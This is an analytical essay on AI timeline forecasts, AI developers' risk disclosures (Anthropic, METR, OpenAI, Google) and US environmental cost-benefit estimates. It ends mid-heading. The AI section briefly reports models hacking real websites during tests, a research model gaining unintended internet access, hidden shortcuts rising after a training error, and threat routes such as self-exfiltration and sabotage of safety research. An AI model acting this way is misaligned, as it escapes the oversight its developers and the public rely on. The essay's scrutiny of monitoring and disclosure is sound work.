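In June 2025, a pseudonymous physicist called titotal criticized a curve in which each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings are complete within 45 months, and the AI can then do tasks of unlimited length. The starting point therefore has almost no effect on when the curve reaches a target such as tasks that take a person a month of work.

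| AI's starting point | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks | 33 months | 24 months |
| One-second tasks | 86 months | 39 months |

An AI that could manage only one-second tasks would be 3,600 times further behind, but under the faster curve it would be delayed by only 15 months. titotal also found that the curve fitted the historical record poorly and that the modellers had done little to justify it.

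Lifland, one of the modellers, conceded several of the points and revised the model. He defended its general shape, arguing that people who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so the last doublings should come easily. That is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure.

The AI Futures Project first moved its forecast dates later, then sharply earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, it wrote that all the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Even if the original date turns out to be about right, titotal's criticism will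 still stand, because the new forecast rests on evidence that wasn't used for the 2025 curve.

If early arrival makes Carlsmith's first step certain and the other five stay the same, his total rises only from 5.1% to 7.9%. The larger effect would come through the later steps, since he thought rapid progress would leave less time to learn from failures.

### Who cites the figures

Lawmakers who responded in September 2026 mostly cited the warning without discussing the number. Democratic senator Mark Kelly said Washington needed to "wake up". Ted Cruz, a Republican, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. President Trump said he wasn't concerned, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

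Opponents of a slowdown don't have to dispute the probability either. Scribner gives their usual argument, that slowing American companies would give China the lead. This argument concerns how much an American rule would reduce the risk, which the extinction estimates leave out.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want more regulation. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks that letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed is a more immediate danger than extinction. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks doomsday coverage hides the fact that American regulators no longer function. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, objects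 that extinction scenarios don't point to any realistic policy. He also has a stake in the debate, as a lawyer with eight copyright cases against AI companies.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, also favours regulating AI but questions what the hazard is. Benthall argues that if AI kills everyone by helping someone build a virus, the hazard is the virus, and governments should spend more on public health whoever designs it. This objection is effective against the bioweapon scenarios but less effective against Carlsmith, who treats the AI itself as the hazard. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination doesn't try to spread, while a power-seeking system would try to defeat whoever was containing it.

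The companies have a great deal at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors thought Anthropic could be worth $2 trillion, according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements that same week. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and said that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

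Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls the accusations of a corporate plot "clearly false". Academics with no company ties give similar estimates, and several prominent people left AI companies to speak out, some giving up large sums. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so a financial interest doesn't always make people alarmed.

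This is persuasive evidence that the warnings are sincere. It doesn't refute Stoller's criticism, because sincere people can still ask for rules that suit their employers. The text of the rules is better evidence of whether they do. A licence that only three companies could afford would support the critics' case, whatever its sponsors believed. A bipartisan House bill proposed in July 2026 would require security audits only from developers of the most powerful models, which spares most small rivals, and would have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors.

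## What AI developers tell regulators and investors about their own risks

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that rated the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its makers' intentions, as "low". A month later, its employee Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The two judgements don't contradict each other, because Anthropic was assessing the models it had by 15 July and Hubinger was talking about future AI. But nobody outside the company can convert "low" into a number to compare with his estimate.

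### The documents and the laws behind them

Developers describe their own risks in several kinds of document. A safety framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company promises to take when a model has them. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its test results. In a risk report, a company judges the danger from all its models together, including those it uses only internally. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe the risks of its business in a registration statement, the S-1.

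| Document | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Whether the company has reworded its promises | Whether it applies them honestly to unreleased models |
| System card | Scores on public tests, by running them again | Scores on private tests and on versions without safeguards |
| Risk report | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated claims | Internal incidents, staff surveys, unreleased models |
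| Safety case | The steps of the argument, if the company publishes it | The evidence for each step |
| S-1 | Whether it agrees with the company's other statements | The internal forecasts behind it |

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice write comparable documents for the AI Office.

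SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks of a catastrophe, but it lets the company decide what counts as material and doesn't require it to estimate a probability. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company may redact trade secrets if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

### Numbers for the tests, words for the risk

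Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American standard for aircraft, under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI companies appeared to have set no such limits. They used capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do.

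Koessler and her colleagues nevertheless advised companies to keep relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce low ones. They still wanted companies to set risk limits and use them to choose the capability thresholds, and thought regulators had the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers' practices still often fitted poorly with established risk management.

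Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured like a risk model. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company defines misalignment risk as expected harm, sorts it into three types, and breaks each type into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm its safeguards fail to prevent. SaferAI uses much the same formula. But Anthropic describes these quantities with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so they can't be multiplied to produce a numerical estimate.

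The phrases also make it unclear how the claims combine. Anthropic concludes that severe, widespread misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely" on four grounds: experience with earlier models ("unlikely"), experiments with training designed to go wrong ("somewhat unlikely"), the training methods it used ("somewhat unlikely") and tests of the finished models ("unlikely"). Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and the starting probability is 50%. If the four grounds are independent, they bring the probability below 2%. If they all rely on the same observations, it stays near 20%. Rasmussen's team faced the same problem with pumps in 1975, but had to give a number that critics could attack.

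Anthropic does give exact figures for things it has measured. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that it had processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its filters against biological weapons were off. On an internal test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

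In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that the share of a model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% after a training error. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These numbers are useful, and Google's are unflattering, but none is a probability of harm.

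Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The chain of claims in Anthropic's report still led to "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. A change in a verbal rating can show the direction, but a reader can't tell from it whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

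### A miscounted survey

In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but rejected its argument. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests, and the absence of any reports of a model automating a whole field, supported it.

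Someone reading only Anthropic's summary could not have found the miscount. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists other evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of faster research.

### The factor of two

Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for AI greatly accelerating research, because a company whose models quickly improve their successors could develop new models faster than it can prepare precautions for them. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

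Anthropic's published August report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

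The company's public statement matched its best guess, which was 1.97. But that estimate had a wide margin of error, so it did not show that the company was below two, and "not yet" implied more certainty than the private text did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

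METR published that review on 5 November together with a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

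Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. The answer depends on how the analyst uses it:

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices, such as how task difficulty is spread | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Staff estimates of how much faster they work themselves | About 12 |

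Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later speed-up look larger. That may partly explain why the figure for all developers is lower, though METR offered other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Public information would also have suggested a slower pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

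The twelvefold figure came from informal polls on Slack, and METR gave it little weight. It doesn't conflict with the other figures. If AI made staff twelve times faster at 55% of the work of building a better model and no faster at the rest, the whole job would still take about half as long.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and hiring and other causes for the rest. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic then meets a threshold of two if every cause counts, but falls just short if only AI's share counts. Little of this reached the news. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding as development moving "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, and left out the range.

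### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers saw the conclusions but little of their support. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In February Anthropic had given two general grounds for redacting such documents: the text might help people misuse its models, or it was commercially sensitive and the public benefit didn't justify releasing it.

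Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. This is believable, since an account of which parts of research AI speeds up most would be valuable to any competitor, and a faster race could make everyone less safe. But keeping the account secret would benefit Anthropic just as much if safety were not a concern, so the safety argument can't be tested by looking at who benefits.

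Anthropic's redactions don't necessarily make the company look safer than it is. Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence. He supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

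The terms of these reviews also vary, and the worth of a METR finding depends on them. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the system card, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off. Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, but the reviewers saw only the internal version of the report. In the November study, METR had sole control of its conclusions and far more data, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR never tried the unreleased models itself.

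### What investors read

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Because the framework counts expected speed-ups, Anthropic accepted the practical consequence that METR's work pointed to, but it did not concede that its August statement had been wrong. If it had relied on an observed speed-up, readers would have asked when the speed-up began, and METR thought it might have been before the August report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and concluded from the assessment and the framework that Anthropic had already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration".

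A more generous explanation is that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and a company that can't determine AI's current contribution might reasonably act on its forecast. Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without the redacted evidence. Investors have one protection that readers of a risk report lack. A company is liable for a materially false registration statement even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. This liability also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer statements about expectations, which are harder to prove false than statements about measurements.

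### Who chooses the yardstick

AI companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic's August report lists new wording for its thresholds on automated research and on biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thought the research wording was harder to follow but acceptable. The weapons threshold now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, so a model that made weapons easier to build in some other way might not cross it. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, but he expects any leading lab to change a threshold if its model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic does list its changes, so readers can compare the versions.

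Anthropic has also proposed a threshold for government action. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company was discussing with lawmakers a draft bill that would let the federal government shut down a model posing an "imminent threat". According to *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026), the model would have to threaten death or serious injury to at least 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through a biological weapon, a huge cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. An independent monitor under the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report its finding to officials, who could then take the evidence to a federal judge.

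Wilkins objects, as the headline makes clear, that the government could act *only* in these cases. Many harms would fall below the threshold, including thousands of small ransomware attacks that together cost billions. The list also omits chemical weapons and harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code covers. The reported terms set a size of harm but no probability, so someone would have to decide how likely 50 casualties must be before a threat is imminent. The 72 hours start only after the monitor has reached a finding, which could take much longer, since METR needed eleven weeks of privileged access to estimate roughly how fast one company was moving.

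The defence quoted at the head of the article is brief, and there is a better one: "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." SB 53 uses close to the same figures to decide what companies must assess and report. Shutting down a product is a far harsher step, and the law normally sets a high bar for it. A company trying only to protect itself would also be unlikely to suggest giving the government the power to shut down its models. The figures become self-serving if Congress adopts them as the limit of all federal oversight, particularly if the same bill overrides stricter state laws.

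On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower one. Perplexity is attractive because two people with the same text and access to the model's probabilities would calculate the same figure, which is not true of a rating such as "low".

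Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and, if used as a limit, would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at programming without making it any better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more powerful. The limit would most restrict the companies that depend most on training models to predict text. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection is sound.

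### Safety cases and the search for good news

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited internet access. It introduced safety cases after the incident. The procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

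Safety cases are common in British industry, though engineers have long argued about them. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at MIT, warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to try to show that it is unsafe instead. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod surveillance aircraft is an example of the problem. Engineers had recently completed it when one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the engineers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger.

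Anthropic's August report is open to the same objection. It argues for safety throughout, claiming that hidden abilities are unlikely, that harm is low and that "threat modeling is sufficient". It also argues that a model pursuing a harmful plan would have to reason about it often enough for the company's monitoring to catch it at least once. Mowshowitz counters with an incident that Anthropic itself disclosed. In 141,006 test runs, its models had unintended access to the open internet, and on three occasions they hacked real websites. The company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

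The report examines eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company's computers or sabotaging safety research. He also argues that showing the company's precautions would block all eight is weak evidence if it designed them with those eight in mind. The evidence would be stronger if someone else had drawn up the list after the precautions were designed.

The usual argument for safety cases is that they lay out the reasoning for others to attack. This worked for the miscounted survey because METR had the unpublished material and was looking for mistakes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can order an outside review of the risk reports, had not ordered one of the August report when the company published it. OpenAI has made part of the search for problems routine by having its strongest models continually try to find weaknesses in its containment. That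 is closer to what Leveson recommended, although the company still chooses the tests and decides when the results are good enough.

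## Environmental rules: the social cost of carbon and industry cost forecasts

Most forecasts about AI are too recent to check against events. But American environmental regulators have argued over interested parties' models for about fifty years, and researchers have compared some of the old forecasts with the actual results. The government also runs a risk model of its own to estimate the social cost of carbon, and recent presidents have changed the estimate by changing two of the model's assumptions.

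### From a ton of carbon dioxide to a dollar figure

The social cost of carbon is the harm, in dollars, that one extra metric ton of carbon dioxide causes. Regulators want the figure because a rule's costs (equipment, labour, financing) have market prices and its climate benefits don't, as the Institute for Policy Integrity's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* explains. The institute supports using the figure. An agency multiplies the tons of emissions a rule would prevent by the social cost and compares the result with what companies would spend to comply.

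Modellers first project population, economic growth and emissions. A climate model turns the emissions into temperatures and sea levels, and damage functions turn those into losses such as failed crops, deaths from heat and flooded land. Then the modellers add one ton, run everything again, and convert the extra damage in each future year into today's money:

social cost = sum over future years of (extra damage in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t)

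Here r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future dollar loses value. In its draft method, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2022) ran the calculation to 2300 with three alternative sets of damage estimates. Every damage function extrapolates, because nobody has observed a modern economy several degrees warmer than today's.

### A dollar of damage in a hundred years

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and much of its damage comes late, so the discount rate matters more here than in almost any other rule.

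| Discount rate | Value today of $1 of damage in 25 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61 cents | 37 cents | 14 cents |
| 3% | 48 cents | 23 cents | 5 cents |
| 7% | 18 cents | 3 cents | 0.1 cents |

In 2003 the White House budget office told agencies to discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The lower rate is roughly the return savers have accepted for putting off spending, and the higher is roughly what private investment earns before tax. There is a sensible argument for 7% when a rule diverts money from factories that would have earned that much and its benefits arrive within a couple of decades. At 7%, preventing a trillion dollars of damage a century from now is worth only about $1.2 billion today. That value would make sense if someone invested the savings at 7% for the whole century and gave the proceeds to the victims, but nobody plans to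 do this.

The best argument for a low discount rate is that we don't know what the rate should be. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A dollar of damage in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1% and a tenth of a cent at 7%, so on average it is worth about 18.5 cents. A constant rate of 1.7% would give the same value, even though the average of the two rates is 4%. Uncertainty lowers the effective rate, and the effect grows with the time horizon.

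Some advocates suggest even lower discount rates. *Comments of the Attorneys General of the States of New York* (2021), from a group of state attorneys general, asked the federal government to consider a rate of 0%, or one that declines over time, to account for harm to later generations. At 0%, damage in 2300 counts as much as damage this year, even if people by then are far richer, and the estimate depends heavily on the year the modeller stops counting. Synapse Energy Economics' *AESC 2021 Supplemental Study* (2021) replaced the 3% rate in the federal government's figure with 1% and recommended $393 per short ton, several times the original.

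### One set of models, several official numbers

Federal agencies have put a value on greenhouse gas reductions since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Obama administration set up a working group to agree on one method, and in 2010 the group published four estimates, all counting damage worldwide. President Trump disbanded the group in March 2017. According to Friends of the Earth (2021), a campaign group, agencies then had to count only damage within the United States and use discount rates of 3% and 7%. President Biden brought the group back on his first day in office. In February 2021 its *Technical Support Document* (Interagency Working Group on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases, 2021) temporarily restored the Obama values, adjusted for inflation.

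| Official figure, for a ton emitted around 2020 | Discount rate | Harm counted | Per metric ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, restored by Biden in 2021 | 3% | Worldwide | $51 |
| Trump, first term | 3% | United States only | About $7 |
| Trump, first term | 7% | United States only | About $1 |
| Biden's EPA, 2023 | 2% | Worldwide | $190 |
| Trump, from May 2025 | None set | United States only, where the law requires an estimate | No figure |

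The first three rows come from largely the same models. LexBlog's *Biden Issues Interim Social Cost of Carbon* (2021) puts the Trump figure at about a seventh of the working group's. At a 3% discount rate, that difference comes from excluding damages outside the United States. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% divides the figure by about seven again. Together, the two choices cut it by a factor of about fifty without any change in the science.

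The rise from $51 to $190 is different because EPA had by then built new climate and damage models. At a discount rate of about 2.5%, the old models gave $76 and the new ones $120, so the new research raised the figure by a bit more than half. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% accounted for the rest of the increase, a factor of about 2.4.

Suppose a rule would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 10 million tons a year at an annual cost of $500 million. If the social cost of carbon is $51 a ton, the rule's climate benefit is $510 million a year, slightly more than its cost. At $190 a ton, the benefit is $1.9 billion, nearly four times the cost. At $7 a ton it is $70 million, and at $1 a ton it is $10 million, both far below the cost.

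A single administration's document can also contain very different estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* shows that the working group's 2021 estimates for a ton emitted in 2030 ranged from $19 at a 5% discount rate to $89 at 2.5%. At 3%, the average was $62 and the 95th percentile of the simulated results was $187, and an advocate could truthfully quote either figure.

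### Good reasons and convenient ones

Counting only domestic harm is defensible because American taxpayers and companies pay for American rules, and most federal analyses count effects on Americans. A worldwide figure is defensible because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a country that ignores harm abroad invites others to ignore harm to it. If seven equal countries could each spend $20 to prevent $49 of damage spread evenly among them, each would get back only $7 from its own spending, and would refuse if it counted only domestic harm. If all seven spent the $20, each would avoid $49 of damage and come out $29 ahead.

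Either position is reasonable, and an agency could publish both numbers. But each administration's choices seem to suit its policy goals. The first Trump administration wanted fewer climate rules, and both of its changes lowered the figure. The Obama working group left out the 7% rate that agencies applied to other rules, and Biden's EPA lowered the rate to 2%. Michaels, Dayaratna and Lewis (2022), in comments for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes climate regulation, complained that the working group's choices "continually err on the side of climate alarm and regulatory ambition".

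They have a point about 7%, although the group could defend leaving it out for damage so far in the future. They also argue that the social cost falls to very low numbers, with a substantial chance of being negative until 2050, when researchers update one leading model with newer evidence on warming and on how carbon dioxide fertilizes crops. This is a proper sensitivity analysis, but it covers only one model, and the models differ greatly on how much plants benefit.

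The 7% rate in Trump's first term was at least the standing rule for every agency. The changes in his second term are harder to justify. On 20 January 2025, an executive order disbanded the working group again and called the calculation logically deficient, poorly grounded in science and politicized. On 5 May, the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on climate damage unless a statute plainly required it, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. According to Argus Media, the guidance predicted that such cases would be "few to none" and told agencies to do the minimum in those cases and count only domestic effects.

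The administration gave a legal reason, that agencies should consider only what their governing statutes require, and a scientific one, that the uncertainties are too great. The legal reason may be right for some statutes. Scientific uncertainty justifies a wide range, and possibly a lower figure, but not leaving the benefit out of the calculation, which in practice sets it at exactly zero. The models that the White House distrusts give no particular support for that value. The memo also questioned whether human activity is changing the climate. Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who helped create the federal figure, told the New York Times that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy, as Friedman reported.

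When EPA announced that it was revisiting the Biden administration's estimate, its administrator, Lee Zeldin, objected that the estimate had "imposed major costs". That objection concerns the estimate's consequences, not its accuracy. EPA also dropped the 2% discount rate for the health benefits of cleaner air and returned to the older, higher rates. Nearly ten months after the executive order behind that change, EPA had not sought peer review or public comment, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that tracks changes to federal environmental websites.

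In early 2026 EPA went further and rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the basis for its climate rules for vehicles. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* recounts that the agency avoided the scientific dispute and argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over climate change, despite a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that it did. If that argument holds up, the size of the social cost of carbon will hardly matter for those rules.

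### Whether to count side benefits

Governments also decide which benefits to count for a rule. In 2011 EPA finished a rule limiting mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal- and oil-fired power plants, and estimated its cost at $9.6 billion a year. It valued the cut in toxic pollutants at only $4 million to $6 million a year. This covered little more than the earnings lost by children whose families eat the fish they catch, because EPA could not put a dollar value on the other effects. But the equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. Counting the cut in fine particles raised the estimated benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

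EPA's mercury rule for power plants had either a net cost of nearly $10 billion a year or a net benefit of at least $27 billion, depending on whether the analysis counted the health benefits of cutting fine particles. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. In 2020 the Trump administration gave the particle benefits little weight and found that regulating was not "appropriate and necessary", though it left the limits in place. The Biden administration took the opposite view and reversed that finding in 2023.

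Critics of counting side benefits argue that an agency that wants fewer particles should regulate particles directly, starting with whichever source is cheapest to clean up. That is a good reason to look for a cheaper rule, but it doesn't justify leaving out the lives saved by the rule under review. Critics also warn that several rules can claim credit for the same reduction, a problem that careful accounting of the baseline can address.

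Agencies also counted side effects long before the mercury rule made them controversial. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reports that EPA subtracted savings from better fuel economy and lower maintenance when it estimated the cost of its vehicle standards. EPA did the same with savings from fewer mineral deposits in pipes when it estimated the cost of a limit on lead in drinking water. An agency that counts these savings has no principled reason to ignore a rule's incidental health benefits.

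The American acid rain programme shows how far cost-benefit forecasts can be from later estimates. Congress passed it in 1990 to protect lakes and forests from sulphur dioxide, and some studies at the time predicted that its benefits would roughly equal its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefit came from a reduction in fine particles, which the programme was not designed to achieve. The lakes and forests recovered slowly, and their recovery alone may not have justified the cost.

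In January 2026 EPA moved to stop considering the economic benefits of cleaner air when it sets limits on common pollutants (Johnson, 2026). The mercury dispute was about whether to count the benefits of reducing particles as a by-product, but now the agency was leaving out those benefits even in rules whose purpose is cleaner air, while still counting what companies would pay. California's privacy agency used a similar model for its automated-decision rules because it lacked data, but EPA had decades of studies on air pollution and health.

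### What the acid rain programme cost

The programme is also the most quoted example of an industry forecast that went wrong. The government issued a limited number of permits, each allowing one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions, and let power companies trade them. A company that can remove a ton for less than the price of a permit will do so and sell the permit, so the price is roughly the cost of removing the last ton.

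In 1997 the economists Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges wrote in The American Prospect that industry had predicted a permit price of $1,500 a ton and EPA $750, but that permits were selling for around $100. The White House also used this comparison to argue that cutting greenhouse gases would be cheap. The trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly objected that early projections for the full programme were only $225 to $500 a ton. The economist Dallas Burtraw, whom Harrington and colleagues cite, thought the correct comparison was between a forecast of $250 and an actual price of about $125. So the programme's marginal cost was roughly half what well-informed people had expected. The claim that it was a tenth depends on choosing the highest forecast anybody made.

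Montero and Ellerman (1998), in *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, worked out why even a good forecast was too high. They compared a detailed 1993 estimate from the power industry's research institute, $273 in 1995 prices, with the actual average of $105 in 1995 and 1996. About 60% of the gap came from cheap low-sulphur coal. Congress had deregulated the railways years earlier, and the falling cost of freight made coal from Wyoming competitive in the Midwest. Another 27% came from investments that companies couldn't undo. Companies that expected permits to be expensive had built scrubbers, which strip sulphur from the smoke. Once the scrubbers were paid for, it made sense to keep running them, which left a surplus of permits.

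The permit price therefore understates what companies spent. By Montero and Ellerman's figures, removing a ton in 1995 cost $187 on average, and $267 with a new scrubber. The total cost that year was $726 million, within the range of $450 million to $860 million that EPA's consultants had forecast in 1990. An advocate can make the forecasts look badly wrong or accurate by choosing whether to quote the permit price or the first year's total.

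The long-range forecasts of total cost were much worse. *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) compared successive forecasts of the yearly cost in 2010, all in 2000 prices.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Yearly cost in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Edison Electric Institute (power companies' lobby) | 1989 | $7.5 billion |
| EPA | 1990 | $6.1 billion |
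| Electric Power Research Institute (industry-funded) | 1998 | $1.7 billion |
| Resources for the Future (independent think tank) | 1998 | $1.1 billion |

If the 1998 estimates are right, the lobby's forecast was at least four times too high, and EPA's was more than three times too high even though EPA wanted the programme. The lobby's financial interest can explain at most the 23% by which its forecast exceeded EPA's. Most of the error was common to both, and came from failing to foresee cheap coal, better scrubbers and how companies would use their freedom to choose.

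### Checking the regulators' forecasts

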